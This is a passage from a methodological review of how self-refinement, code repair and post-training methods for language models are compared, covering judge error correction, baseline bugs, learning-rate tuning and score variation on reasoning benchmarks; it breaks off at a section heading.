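Voting requires answers that can be matched automatically. Two essays on the same question never match word for word, and two programs can do the same job with quite different code. The best objection to judging self-refinement by the equal-budget results in mathematics is that those experiments compare it with voting, which can't be used on prose, and do so on tasks where a model's criticism is probably least useful. A model that can't tell whether 6 is the right answer to a word problem about cookies may still notice that an essay ignores half the question.

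The answer format can change the result. In *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025) gave six models the same questions in free-text and multiple-choice form, with up to five rounds of self-correction. In free text, accuracy typically rose for a round or two, then levelled off or fell as the models replaced correct answers with wrong ones. With multiple choice, the models changed few answers, whether from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

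So refinement may still help with a letter or a legal argument, even if it scores lower than majority voting on GSM8K. Showing that it helps requires a different baseline and a different scoring method, and both are harder to get right.

### What Self-Refine's preference scores measured

GSM8K was only one of seven tasks on which Madaan and colleagues tested Self-Refine in 2023. These are their results for GPT-4:

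| Task | Measure | GPT-4 alone (%) | With Self-Refine (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Problems solved | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| Making code faster | Programs improved | 27.3 | 36.0 |
| Using 20 to 30 given words | Words included | 15.0 | 45.0 |
| Making code readable | Well-named variables, according to GPT-4 | 27.4 | 56.2 |
| Reversing a review's sentiment | Comparisons won | 3.8 | 36.2 |
| Replying in a conversation | Comparisons won | 25.4 | 74.6 |
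| Inventing an acronym | Comparisons won | 30.4 | 56.0 |

The gain in mathematics was negligible, and the feedback explains why. ChatGPT found nothing wrong with 94% of its own solutions.

The last three rows show how often an AI judge preferred the plain or the refined output when comparing them side by side, although they look like before-and-after scores. The two conversation figures add up to 100% because they are shares of the same vote. If refinement had made no difference, each would have been about 50%, so the apparent 49-point gain is a lead of 25 points over an even split. The paper's headline improvement of about 20 points averages such vote margins with differences in accuracy, so it has no clear meaning.

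Human judges also preferred the refined replies, though by a smaller margin. Across 100 of GPT-4's conversations, the refined reply won 54 comparisons, the plain one won 16 and 30 were ties. Madaan and colleagues did the judging themselves. They didn't know which reply was which, but they describe the refined ones as "generally more elaborate", so they may often have been able to guess. Asking for a fuller reply in the first prompt might have won many of the same votes.

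In their best evidence, human judges compared one refined output from ChatGPT with four ordinary samples and preferred the refined output to all four. This is a demanding test, because even a perfect method of choosing among the four samples would have lost. But four rounds of refinement take nine calls, and the initial prompts had the weaknesses that Huang et al. and Kamoi et al. later found.

Attempts to make code faster are easier to score because a computer can time the programs. An earlier method that generated 32 versions of each program and kept the best improved 38.3% of programs, while GPT-4 with Self-Refine improved 36.0%. Self-Refine used at most four versions, so it was more sample-efficient, but the two methods probably used different base models.

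### RefineBench: scoring essays with a checklist

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields. The problems include essay questions from South Korean universities and the California bar exam, as well as mathematics. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes/no questions, such as whether an essay correctly identifies the main phenomenon in a passage. GPT-4.1 answers these questions for every response, and a response passes only if it meets every item on the checklist.

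After its first response, a model can revise its answer up to four times. In self-refinement, the model is prompted to improve its answer or stop if nothing is left to improve. In guided refinement, the prompt lists the checklist items that the last response failed.

| Model | First response (% passing) | After self-refinement (%) | After guided refinement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 94.7 |
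| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 95.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 98.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 91.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 30.1 |

No model gained more than 2.6 points without guidance. None of the 34 models is current, so this result is weak evidence of what today's models can do, but the benchmark's design is still instructive.

The guided scores are high partly because the feedback comes from the same checklist that determines the score. A checklist item can also contain part of the solution, since the prompt used to write the checklists asks for specific facts and intermediate conclusions. For a mathematics problem, this gives the model part of the answer. Such feedback is more realistic for an essay, where a user often knows what is missing. The guided results show that large models can act on precise feedback, but not that they can produce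 it.

In another experiment, Lee and colleagues showed the models the full checklist after the first response, without marking which items had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score then rose from 29.5% to 75.8%, and Llama-3.1-70B's from 4.7% to 48.2%. Lee and colleagues conclude that the models can revise but don't know what to fix. That may be right, but the models wrote their first responses without the checklist. Including it in the first prompt might have produced much of the gain in one call, as happened when Huang and colleagues added the missing instruction to the word-inclusion task.

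The scoring rule also affects whether a method appears to help. When Gemini 2.5 Pro refined its own responses, the share that passed rose by 1.8 percentage points, but the average share of checklist items satisfied fell from 72.5% to 71.4%. Whether refinement improved the score therefore depends on whether nearly complete answers get partial credit.

GPT-5's first responses passed more often than GPT-4.1's but satisfied fewer items on average (53.4% against 67.9%). This would make sense if some responses were excellent and others were empty or unfinished. A plausible cause is the 10,000-token limit, which may have to cover reasoning as well as the answer. If so, some of GPT-5's small gain could come from finishing answers rather than improving them.

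The results on law questions give some support to the objection to relying on mathematics. On these questions, self-refinement raised Claude Opus 4.1's score by 7.8 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 5.0, much more than either gained in mathematics. But there are only 142 law questions, so these gains amount to about 11 and 7 questions, and GPT-5 showed the opposite pattern.

### How a judge's mistakes change a gain

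In a check on 100 responses, GPT-4.1 agreed with human experts about 90% of the time on whether a response satisfied a checklist item. An error rate like this does more than add noise. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how it shifts a score, using two properties of the judge. Its sensitivity, $q_1$, is the chance that it accepts a right answer, and its specificity, $q_0$, is the chance that it rejects a wrong one. If the true accuracy is $\theta$, the judge will on average report

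$$p = q_1\theta + (1-q_0)(1-\theta)$$

The first term counts right answers that the judge accepts, and the second counts wrong answers that get through. Solving for $\theta$ gives the correction:

$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, and refinement raises true accuracy from 50% to 60%. The measured accuracy will rise from 60% to 66%, so both scores are too high and the measured gain is 6 points instead of 10. Applying the correction to 66% gives the true figure of (0.66 − 0.3)/0.6, or 60%.

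This works only if the judge has the same error rates for both methods. Refined answers are often longer and more polished, so the judge might accept 40% of the wrong ones instead of 30%. If true accuracy stayed at 50%, the reported score would still rise from 60% to 65%. Correcting both scores with the original error rates would increase this false gain from 5 points to about 8.

The remedy is to have people label a sample of answers from each method and estimate the judge's error rates separately for each method, but this takes many labels. With this judge and a reported score of 30%, about 200 labelled answers, split evenly between right and wrong, give a 95% interval roughly 10 points wide, even with unlimited test questions. That is too wide to detect a gain of about 2 points, which is what the best models achieved on RefineBench.

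### Repairing code against writing it again

Code can be run, so unit tests (small checks that a program gives the right output for a given input) can replace both the vote and the AI judge. *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* (Olausson, Inala and colleagues, 2023) used unit tests in an early comparison where each method wrote the same number of programs. In self-repair, the model starts by writing some programs. If they all fail the tests, the model sees each program with its error message, explains what went wrong and writes a new version. The baseline writes every program from scratch. Either method succeeds if any of its programs passes every test.

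The result depended on how the model divided its budget. On 300 problems from APPS, a set of programming challenges, GPT-4 did best when it started with many different programs:

- Ten programs with one repair each, up to 20 in all, succeeded 1.05 times as often as 20 fresh programs.
- Two programs with ten repairs each, up to 22 in all, succeeded 0.97 times as often as 22 fresh programs.

These are ratios, so if fresh programs solved 60% of the problems, the better split would solve 63%. The difference probably arises because a larger set of first attempts is more likely to include one that is nearly right. At best, repair beat fresh sampling by 8% for GPT-4 on APPS and by 10% for Code Llama on HumanEval, again as ratios.

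Counting programs slightly favours repair because it ignores the explanation that comes with each repair. Olausson and colleagues repeated the comparison by counting the tokens written instead and found the same broad pattern, although repair helped somewhat less when the model worked on one program at a time.

Both methods also used the full set of tests that determined the final score. This makes the comparison reasonably even, but the success rates are higher than a programmer with only a few tests could expect. Repair received more information from the tests, since an error message could include a failing input and the correct output, while the baseline used only whether a program had passed. If anything, the small gains from repair overstate its advantage.

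Poor explanations of the mistakes limited how many repairs worked. When GPT-4 explained GPT-3.5's mistakes on APPS, the share of repairs that worked rose from 4.7% to 11.5%. For 40 of GPT-4's own failed programs, replacing its explanations with ones written by people raised the share from 33.3% to 52.6%. The people could read GPT-4's explanations before writing their own, so the experiment measures what a person can add to them. GPT-4's explanations were clearly wrong in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the people's.

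### One model in four agent programs

Newer coding systems work inside an agent program, often called a harness, that lets the model search files, edit them and run tests. Le, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents*, measured how much the harness matters compared with training. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on example solutions, then trained it with reinforcement learning on attempts from four harnesses: Aider, OpenHands, Qwen Code and SWE-agent. In one version of the reinforcement learning, they compared each attempt's reward with the rewards of other attempts at the same task in the same harness, and in the other they compared it with attempts from all four harnesses. They tested on 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified.

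Averaged over the four harnesses, reinforcement learning raised the share of problems solved by 0.48 percentage points for the first version and 0.77 for the second. Even the larger gain could be due to chance, since its 99% interval runs from −0.21 to +1.75. The choice of harness made a much bigger difference, with the average share solved across six versions of the model rising from 2.1% in Aider to 9.3% in OpenHands, a gap of 7.1 points. Someone who tested the original model in Aider and the trained one in OpenHands could report a gain of about 7 points even if the training had no effect.

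Keeping the harness fixed removes this confound, but the model may still have learned to use one set of tools rather than to program better. Le and colleagues therefore added a fifth, very simple harness that the model had never trained in. The two versions' scores in that harness changed by −0.03 and +0.13 points. Neither change was distinguishable from zero, but the intervals are too wide to rule out that some skill carried over.

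All these scores are very low, so even a gain of 0.77 points raises the model's score by more than a tenth. The low scores also limit what these results show about better models. A model that solves most of the problems might depend much less on its harness, or gain much more from training.

### What refinement should have to beat

A single sample is a fair baseline only for showing that refinement has some effect, and only if the prompt used to generate it is as complete as the critic's prompt.

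For prose, the closest substitute for a vote is best-of-N, in which the model that would have criticised one draft instead picks the best of several, using the same criteria and the same total number of tokens. In the conversation task, Madaan and colleagues had the model score its refined replies and kept the one with the highest score. They could have used the same scoring to choose among several first drafts. Neither their study nor RefineBench includes this baseline, so neither settles whether refining an essay beats writing several and choosing one.

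The judge that picks the winning draft should be separate from the one that scores it. The judge in the earlier example accepts 30% of wrong answers, so if its mistakes are independent, it has a 76% chance of accepting at least one of four wrong drafts. If the same judge also gave the score, best-of-N would get credit for finding drafts that the judge wrongly accepts. Refinement has the same problem if the critic also does the scoring. The same independent judge should score the outputs of both methods, preferably with people checking a sample from each.

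A longer single attempt is a third option, and it matters most for models that reason before they answer. On RefineBench, Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when it could reason for longer, but further rounds of revision helped little, however long it reasoned. Spending the revision tokens on the first attempt might therefore have improved the answers more.

For code, the baseline should be fresh attempts in the same harness, with access to the same tests. If the model has to write its own tests, both methods should use the same ones and be scored on a separate hidden set of tests.

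## Training experiments with the same base model and the same data

Researchers can remove many confounds by retraining competing methods from the same base model and on the same problems. Many of the methods in these experiments are self-improvement in a broad sense, because the model learns from its own graded answers. The comparison is still unfair if one method gets better settings than another, or if the code for one of them doesn't work.

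### Eight methods in one program

Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on GSM8K problems, in about 240 runs. The eight main methods shared the same code for loading data, updating weights and scoring answers. They belong to three groups:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce worked solutions.
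- Preference methods train it on its own answers, marked as better or worse. Li tested DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO.
- Online reinforcement learning (RL) has the model write new answers during training and rewards the correct ones. Li tested three versions of GRPO, which samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The best version was SGRPO.

Methods within a group differ mainly in their loss function, the formula that training tries to minimise. For DPO it is

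$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_0(y_w)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_0(y_l)}\right]\right)$$

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives to answer y, and π₀(y) is the base model's probability for the same answer. The better answer is y_w and the worse one is y_l. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. The loss falls as the model's preference for y_w over y_l grows relative to the base model's. SimPO leaves the base model out of the formula, averages each answer's log-probability over its length, and requires the better answer to score higher by a set margin.

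Li estimates that model size changes GSM8K accuracy by about 50 points, the general type of training by about 10, online instead of offline training by about 9, and the loss function by about 1. The order is plausible, but the smaller figures depend on which methods one compares. On the 1.5B model, for example, SGRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points but SFT by only 3.6.

The estimate for the loss function is the weakest. Li compared DPO with 19 alternatives on the 1.5B model, with five runs each, and found none significantly better. But their average scores ranged from 11.5 points below DPO to 4.1 points above it, with ORPO the highest. With so few runs and a strict correction for 19 comparisons, an alternative needed a lead of roughly 6 points to count as significant. ORPO's lead could therefore be real, and the result doesn't show that these loss functions are equivalent.

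Within online RL, changing the loss had a much larger effect. On the 1.5B model, SGRPO scored 58.0%, GSPO 39.6% and CISPO 5.2%. CISPO's training broke down, and GSPO's score comes from an early checkpoint, which may explain part of its gap to SGRPO. Smaller changes to the loss seem to matter less. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), four variants of the GRPO loss gave a 1B model average scores between 49.7% and 53.7% on GSM8K.

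Li also found a bug that had hidden how much scores vary between training runs. Researchers measure this variation by repeating a run with different random seeds, but the program that shuffled the training data didn't use the seed, so most of the repeated runs were identical. On the 1.5B model, the scores of DPO, IPO and KTO differed by at most 1.2 points before the fix and by up to 3.2 points after it. Li reran the 1.5B and 3B experiments but not the 7B ones, so each 7B score in effect comes from a single run.

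### Rankings that depend on the test

The table shows how much the ranking changed with model size, task and answer matching. Strict matching accepts only answers in the expected format, while flexible matching is more lenient about where the number appears.

| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K, strict (%) | 7B, GSM8K, strict (%) | 7B, GSM8K, flexible (%) | 1.5B, MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.2 | 75.8 | – | – |
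| SFT | 54.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 | 27.0 |
| DPO | 49.1 | 83.9 | 85.0 | 26.5 |
| IPO | 52.2 | 81.4 | 83.1 | – |
| KTO | 51.2 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 26.6 |
| SimPO | 38.7 | 85.8 | 81.0 | 26.7 |
| SGRPO | 58.0 | – | – | 26.6 |

With strict matching, SimPO scored 15.7 points below SFT on the 1.5B model and 9.4 points above it on the 7B model. Li attributes this reversal to model size. But with flexible matching, SimPO leads SFT by only 0.7 points on the 7B model, and DPO comes first. Most of SimPO's 9.4-point lead therefore comes from how the two models present their answers.

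Answer matching matters even more for the 3B model, because it determines whether SFT appears to help or hurt. SFT raised the model's strict score from 10.7% to 18.0% but lowered its flexible score from 62.9% to 44.3%.

Part of the 50-point effect of size also comes from format, because with strict matching the untrained 3B model scored lower than the untrained 0.5B model, which scored 19.6%. The 0.5B model also had a different prompt, without the eight worked examples included in the prompts for the 1.5B and 7B models.

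The low starting scores are another reason for caution. In Mirzaei's tests, the instruction-tuned 1.5B model from the same family scored 72.0% on 150 GSM8K questions with a single greedy attempt and no further training, while Li's best result for that size after training is 58.0%. Part of what the model learned was probably how to answer under Li's test set-up.

On MATH, the five methods that Li tested scored within 0.54 points of one another. With 5,000 questions and scores near 27%, each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points, so the order of the methods is mostly noise. On three general reasoning benchmarks, the trained 1.5B models also averaged within half a point of one another, and none differed from the untrained model by more than 0.3 points. The methods differed clearly only on GSM8K, whose training problems they had all used.

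### A baseline that dropped most of its training data

In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found a more serious problem with a comparison that looked well controlled. The standard way to train a reasoning model is SFT on solutions from a stronger model, followed by RL. Several recent papers instead proposed mixed-policy methods, which combine the two, and reported that these beat the standard sequence. Five of the methods shared a base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and a dataset of about 46,000 problems with solutions from DeepSeek-R1.

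Some of the SFT baselines, however, came from software with two bugs. The first was in DeepSpeed, a library that many training programs use:

1. A GPU often cannot hold a whole batch of long solutions at once, so the program splits the batch into micro-batches.
2. For each micro-batch, it calculates a gradient, which specifies how to change each weight to reduce the error. It should add these gradients together before changing any weights.
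3. To save GPU memory, the optimizer, which makes the changes, can run on the ordinary processor (CPU). The program then has to copy the gradients there.
4. A misplaced line of code made the copy only after the first micro-batch. The GPU went on adding up the later gradients, but they never reached the optimizer.

With eight micro-batches per update, for example, seven-eighths of the solutions would have no effect on the model. Training would still run without an error message and the model would still improve, so it would look like a working but mediocre baseline. The bug entered DeepSpeed in September 2024. Limozin's note accompanying the repair, *Fix zero 1 and 2 CPU-offloaded gradient norm*, links to a comment on the change that introduced the bug, which had already pointed out the problem.

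The second bug, in a program called OpenRLHF, gave some tokens too much weight. Suppose one group of solutions has 100 tokens with an average loss of 1, and another has 900 tokens with an average loss of 2. The average over all 1,000 tokens is 1.9, but the program averaged the two group averages and got 1.5. Each token in the shorter group therefore counted nine times as much as one in the longer group. Averaging this way is harmless in pretraining, where programs usually pack text into groups of equal length, but solutions to math problems vary a lot in length.

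Limozin and colleagues fixed the bugs separately and together, training each version three times. They also trained a baseline with verl, a separate program that doesn't use DeepSpeed. The scores are averages over six benchmarks, five of them in mathematics.

| SFT baseline, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenRLHF with both bugs | 48.3 |
| Averaging bug fixed | 49.1 |
| Optimizer bug fixed | 53.4 |
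| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| verl | 53.8 |

The optimizer bug accounts for nearly all of the 5.7-point difference. The averaging bug made the training loss more erratic, but its effect on the score is small enough to be due to chance. The close match with verl is good evidence that no other large bug remains, since two independent programs are unlikely to fail in the same way.

The mixed-policy methods ran in verl, so the optimizer bug lowered only the scores of the baselines they were compared with. The comparison might still have been valid if the bug had affected both sides equally.

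A third baseline was weak because of its settings. Fu and colleagues compared SRFT, their mixed-policy method, with an SFT baseline whose learning rate was ten times lower than the one used for two of the other methods, and whose batches were twice as large. The learning rate sets how far the weights move at each update. Limozin and colleagues reproduced that baseline and got 48.3%, compared with 53.8% using the other papers' settings. With those settings, SRFT's lead over SFT falls from 7.6 points to 2.1.

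### The comparison after the repairs

The next table compares the repaired baselines with all five mixed-policy methods. The averages cover six mathematics benchmarks for Qwen and five for Llama.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B (%) | Llama-3.1-8B (%) | Source of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 52.2 | 33.9 | New runs |
| SFT, then RL | 57.0 | 43.7 | New runs |
| SFT, then a short RL stage | 55.6 | – | New runs |
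| LUFFY | 46.3 | 14.4 | One new run per model |
| ReLIFT | 48.8 | 15.6 | One new run per model |
| SRFT | 53.2 | 16.2 | Copied from its paper |
| Prefix-RFT | 51.8 | 17.0 | Copied from its paper |
| HPT | 52.7 | 21.5 | Copied from its paper |

On Qwen, SFT followed by RL leads the best mixed-policy method by 3.8 points. The copied scores come from other test set-ups, which could explain some of the lead, and the new runs of the competing methods didn't fully reproduce the published results. LUFFY scored 46.3% in the new run but 50.1% in its own paper. Even with the published score, it would trail SFT followed by RL by 6.9 points.

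The full version of SFT followed by RL also used more computation. Limozin and colleagues' estimates for the SFT stage and for 50 steps of RL imply about 1.4 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations for SFT plus the full 500 steps of RL, roughly twice LUFFY's total. The short version, with 50 steps of RL, is the better test because it used less computation than the methods it was compared with: 3.6 × 10¹⁹ operations, against 6.7 × 10¹⁹ for LUFFY and 8.8 × 10¹⁹ for ReLIFT. It beat both by a wide margin. However, it had a higher RL learning rate chosen for the shorter schedule, while LUFFY and ReLIFT kept their original settings.

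The 22-point lead on Llama is harder to interpret. Earlier papers had given Llama a simplified prompt because it reportedly couldn't follow the full one. Limozin and colleagues found that it could once SFT was working properly, and they used the full prompt in their own experiments. That makes the prompts equal but may disadvantage LUFFY and ReLIFT, which don't begin with a separate SFT stage. The three copied scores, which come from the simplified prompt, are only slightly higher, so the prompt probably explains only a small part of the gap. Limozin and colleagues' explanation, which I think is more likely, is that Llama starts out with so little skill in mathematics that RL has few correct answers to reward until SFT has taught it some.

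Mixed-policy training could still be useful. SRFT had the highest average on three tests of science and general knowledge, at 62.5% compared with 59.9% for SFT followed by RL. None of these papers tried a mixed-policy stage after a proper SFT stage. It's also uncertain how many of the published baselines had the bugs. LUFFY's did, and Prefix-RFT reused LUFFY's baselines, but the ReLIFT and HPT papers don't give enough detail to check.

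A later experiment with better-tuned competing methods produced a closer result. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Beats Joint*, combined RL with on-policy distillation, in which a larger model grades each token the smaller one writes. They gave every method the same number of training steps and tuned the weights that some joint methods use to mix the two signals. For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, distillation followed by RL averaged 80.6% on logic puzzles, 11.7 points ahead of the best joint method. On mathematics it averaged 31.8%, statistically tied with the three strongest competing methods.

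### Who gets the tuning

Poor settings can weaken a baseline as much as broken code can. Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rate Matters*, examined 64 papers on variants of LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones fixed. Of these papers, 46 based their results on a single fixed learning rate, and only one varied all three of the settings that Lee and colleagues consider most important.

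They then compared ordinary LoRA with nine variants over a wide range of learning rates. One variant, PiSSA, uses the largest components of the original weights to set the starting values of its added weights. The table shows average accuracy on GSM8K and MATH after training Gemma-3-1B with batches of 64.

| Learning rate | LoRA (%) | PiSSA (%) | PiSSA's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00002 | 9.1 | 13.7 | +4.6 |
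| 0.0002 | 17.5 | 20.7 | +3.1 |
| 0.0006 | 20.5 | 19.1 | −1.4 |
| 0.0011 | 19.8 | 15.5 | −4.3 |
| Best for each method | 20.5 | 20.7 | +0.2 |

A researcher who uses the same learning rate for PiSSA and LoRA could honestly report that either method is better, depending on the rate. PiSSA learns faster at low rates because the loss has higher curvature around its starting point, but it also needs smaller steps for the same reason. On Qwen3-0.6B, all ten methods finished within 0.84 points of one another when each used its best learning rate.

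*Tune the Baseline First* (2026), a paper on pretraining optimizers, has a useful measure called survival, which is the gap between two methods after tuning both, divided by the gap before tuning. At the lowest learning rate in the table, PiSSA's lead is 4.6 points before tuning and 0.2 points after, so about 5% of the lead survives.

This is also a problem for Li's 240 runs. Li used a learning rate of 0.000001 for every method, including on the 7B model, which was trained with LoRA because it was too large for full fine-tuning on the available hardware. In the experiments on Gemma-3-1B, LoRA worked best at rates at least 200 times higher. The best rate for Li's 7B model could be lower than that because the models and data differ, but SFT gained only 0.6 points, which may mean that SFT had barely trained the model. LoRA and full fine-tuning gave similar results on the 3B model, but Li compared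 them only at this one learning rate. Li also ran the 20 versions of DPO with their published default settings, so it is unclear how they would compare after tuning.

One way to deal with unequal tuning is to tune the baseline more. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, compared GRPO with rejection sampling fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own correct answers. Both started from Qwen3-4B-Base and used the same answer checker and the same set of at most 100 counting problems. Chaudhry tried 27 combinations of settings and training problems for the baseline but used a single existing recipe for GRPO. GRPO still scored 8.4 to 10.9 points higher on 300 test problems, so a lack of tuning for the baseline can't easily explain the gap. If GRPO had scored lower, the result would have been ambiguous, because GRPO might have needed tuning too.

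Chaudhry also wrote down the main predictions and the standard for success before training began. Two further checks make the result more convincing. GRPO's answers hit the token limit more often, so Chaudhry recalculated the scores with every unfinished baseline answer counted as right and every unfinished GRPO answer as wrong. GRPO still led by at least 6 points. Another run rewarded any answer in the correct format, whether or not it was right. This raised accuracy on sampled answers from 42.5% to 60.3%, more than half of GRPO's gain on that measure, but lowered greedy accuracy, the main measure, from 67.3% to 63.7%.

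The tuned baseline was still weak. It barely improved on the base model, and only 595 of its 7,961 training answers in the mixed-difficulty set came from hard problems. Collecting new answers three times from the improving model, instead of once from the base model, closed about 30% of the largest gap. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) reports that SFT can generalise better than RL when it has a carefully mixed dataset and as many sampled answers to draw on as RL. Chaudhry therefore claims only that GRPO beat this version of the baseline at this budget.

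### Why few experiments match everything

Li's whole study took about 235 GPU-hours and cost roughly $705. It was cheap partly because it used only one learning rate per method. One run on the 7B model took about 5.8 GPU-hours, so testing five methods at five learning rates, with three runs each, would take about 435 GPU-hours for that model alone. Chaudhry used 253 GPU-hours on one base model and one kind of puzzle, choosing repeated runs and a tuned baseline over a second model or task. Because of the cost, Limozin and colleagues ran LUFFY and ReLIFT, the two competing methods they retrained, only once on each base model.

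These results come from a narrow set of models and tasks. The experiments by Li, by Chaudhry, and by Li, Chen and colleagues used only Qwen models, and Limozin and colleagues added one Llama model. The largest model in any of the experiments was Llama-2-13B, in the LoRA study. Most of the tasks are mathematics or puzzles with answers that a program can check. In Li's tests under strict matching, the ranking of methods changed between the 3B and 7B models, so there is little reason to expect it to hold for models many times larger.

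## Retesting published models under one test set-up

Retraining models with every competing method is expensive, but many groups publish their trained models, which anyone can download and test in the same way. Retesting is cheap and removes differences in the test set-up, but not differences in base models or training data.

The differences in set-up can be large. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) lists how the developers of 21 reasoning models tested them. Temperatures ranged from 0 to 0.7, and limits on answer length ranged from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens. Some developers reported a single run and others an average of 64 runs.

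### One model, many scores

Hochlehnert and colleagues first measured how much a score changes when the model stays the same. They tested nine open models that write long chains of reasoning, six with 1.5 billion parameters and three with 7 billion, on MATH-500, AIME 2024 (30 questions) and AMC 2023 (40 questions). They used the evaluation program LightEval on one type of GPU, with a temperature of 0.8 and a limit of 32,768 tokens, except when varying one of these factors.

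| What changed | How they tested it | Reported variation (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | 20 runs per model | 5 to 15 |
| Temperature | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | Up to 15 |
| Top-p | 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 | Up to 8 |
| Hardware | Five computing clusters | Up to 8 on AIME 2024 |
| Evaluation program | LightEval and Evalchemy | Up to 4.5 on AIME 2024 |

Top-p restricts sampling to the most likely tokens, keeping just enough to cover a chosen share of the probability, such as 90%. Higher values of top-p and temperature tended to raise accuracy, but higher temperatures also made scores less stable.

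Hochlehnert and colleagues call the variation between seeds a standard deviation. But in their later results for the same nine models, the standard deviations on AIME 2024 are only 3 to 8 points, so the 15-point figure is probably the gap between a model's best and worst runs. Even a 15-point gap is only four or five questions out of 30. The team recommends averaging at least ten runs on tests this small.

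Some of the other variation is probably leftover noise from the seeds. If single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points, averages of ten runs still have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points. The best of eleven such averages would typically beat the worst by about 5 points even if the setting had no effect. That could explain much of the variation for top-p, but not the 15 points for temperature. With five clusters, chance would typically produce a gap of about 4 points between the best and worst. The evaluation program mattered for only one of the two models tested, and the 4.5-point difference for that model comes from four answers out of 90.

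The token limit and the prompt had clearer effects. Short limits cut off solutions before they reached an answer. Instruction-tuned models did best with a mathematics prompt inside their own chat template, the markers placed around user messages during training, and lost accuracy without the template.

### Which gains survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues retested more than 30 models on six mathematics benchmarks, using the same software and the same rented hardware throughout. They averaged scores over ten runs on AIME and AMC and over three runs on the larger benchmarks. They recommend a generous token limit, the correct chat template, and answer matching that recognises equivalent expressions. Anyone publishing a score should release the code, prompts and outputs with it.

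They advise tuning temperature and top-p separately for each model, then keeping them fixed across benchmarks. This is fairer than using one temperature for every model, but the tuning should use questions outside the test. Picking the best of eleven noisy averages on the test itself would add about 2.5 points to a model's score by chance.

The table shows some of the models trained with RL. R1-Distill-1.5B had already learned to reason by training on solutions from DeepSeek's much larger R1, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B had only been pretrained.

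| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | Average of six benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **R1-Distill-1.5B** | 28.7 | 22.3 | 84.9 | 48.4 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 84.2 | 48.0 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 86.6 | 50.3 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 | 86.6 | 51.5 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 87.9 | 52.9 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 87.8 | 53.0 |
| **Qwen2.5-Math-7B** | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 | 32.7 |
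| SimpleRL-Zoo | 22.7 | 10.7 | 76.9 | 40.3 |
| LIMR | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 | 41.9 |
| Oat-Zero | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 | 43.4 |
| Qwen's own instruction-tuned version | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 | 42.1 |

The gains of 10 to 15 points reported for Open-RS on several benchmarks disappeared on retesting. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly on R1-Distill-1.5B. That seems too harsh on FastCuRL, whose average is almost identical to DeepScaleR's. DeepScaleR's advantage is mainly 3.3 points on AIME 2025, which is equivalent to one question.

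RL improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B much more, adding 12 to 15 points on MATH-500. On AIME 2024, LIMR gained 10.0 points and Oat-Zero gained 7.3, but on AIME 2025 their scores changed by only −0.9 and +0.1. Hochlehnert and colleagues attribute the difference between the two years to overfitting, meaning that the developers' choices had come to suit the older exam. A harder 2025 exam could also produce a similar pattern.

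They also conclude that instruction tuning generally beats RL. For this base model the evidence is mixed. Oat-Zero has a slightly higher average than Qwen's instruction-tuned version, but a lower one if AIME 2024 is excluded.

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) also retested published models in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, averaging 32 runs on AIME 2024. Open-RS3 scored 30.9% instead of the published 46.7%, STILL-3 31.5% instead of 39.3%, and DeepScaleR 38.5% instead of 43.1%. All three retest scores are within about 3 points of Hochlehnert and colleagues' figures.

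The published score for Open-RS3 is 17 points above the first retest's average. The standard deviation between runs was 4.6 points, so one lucky run is unlikely to explain the gap. A different set-up, or choosing the best of several saved versions of the model, could have contributed.

Retesting can raise a score as well as lower it. One of Nvidia's 1.5B models scored 85.7% on AMC 2023 when retested, up from a published 79.3%. Tu and colleagues warn that some of the published figures came from different sampling settings or ways of averaging, so they treat the gaps as evidence that scores are sensitive to the set-up.

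### How a low starting score inflates a gain

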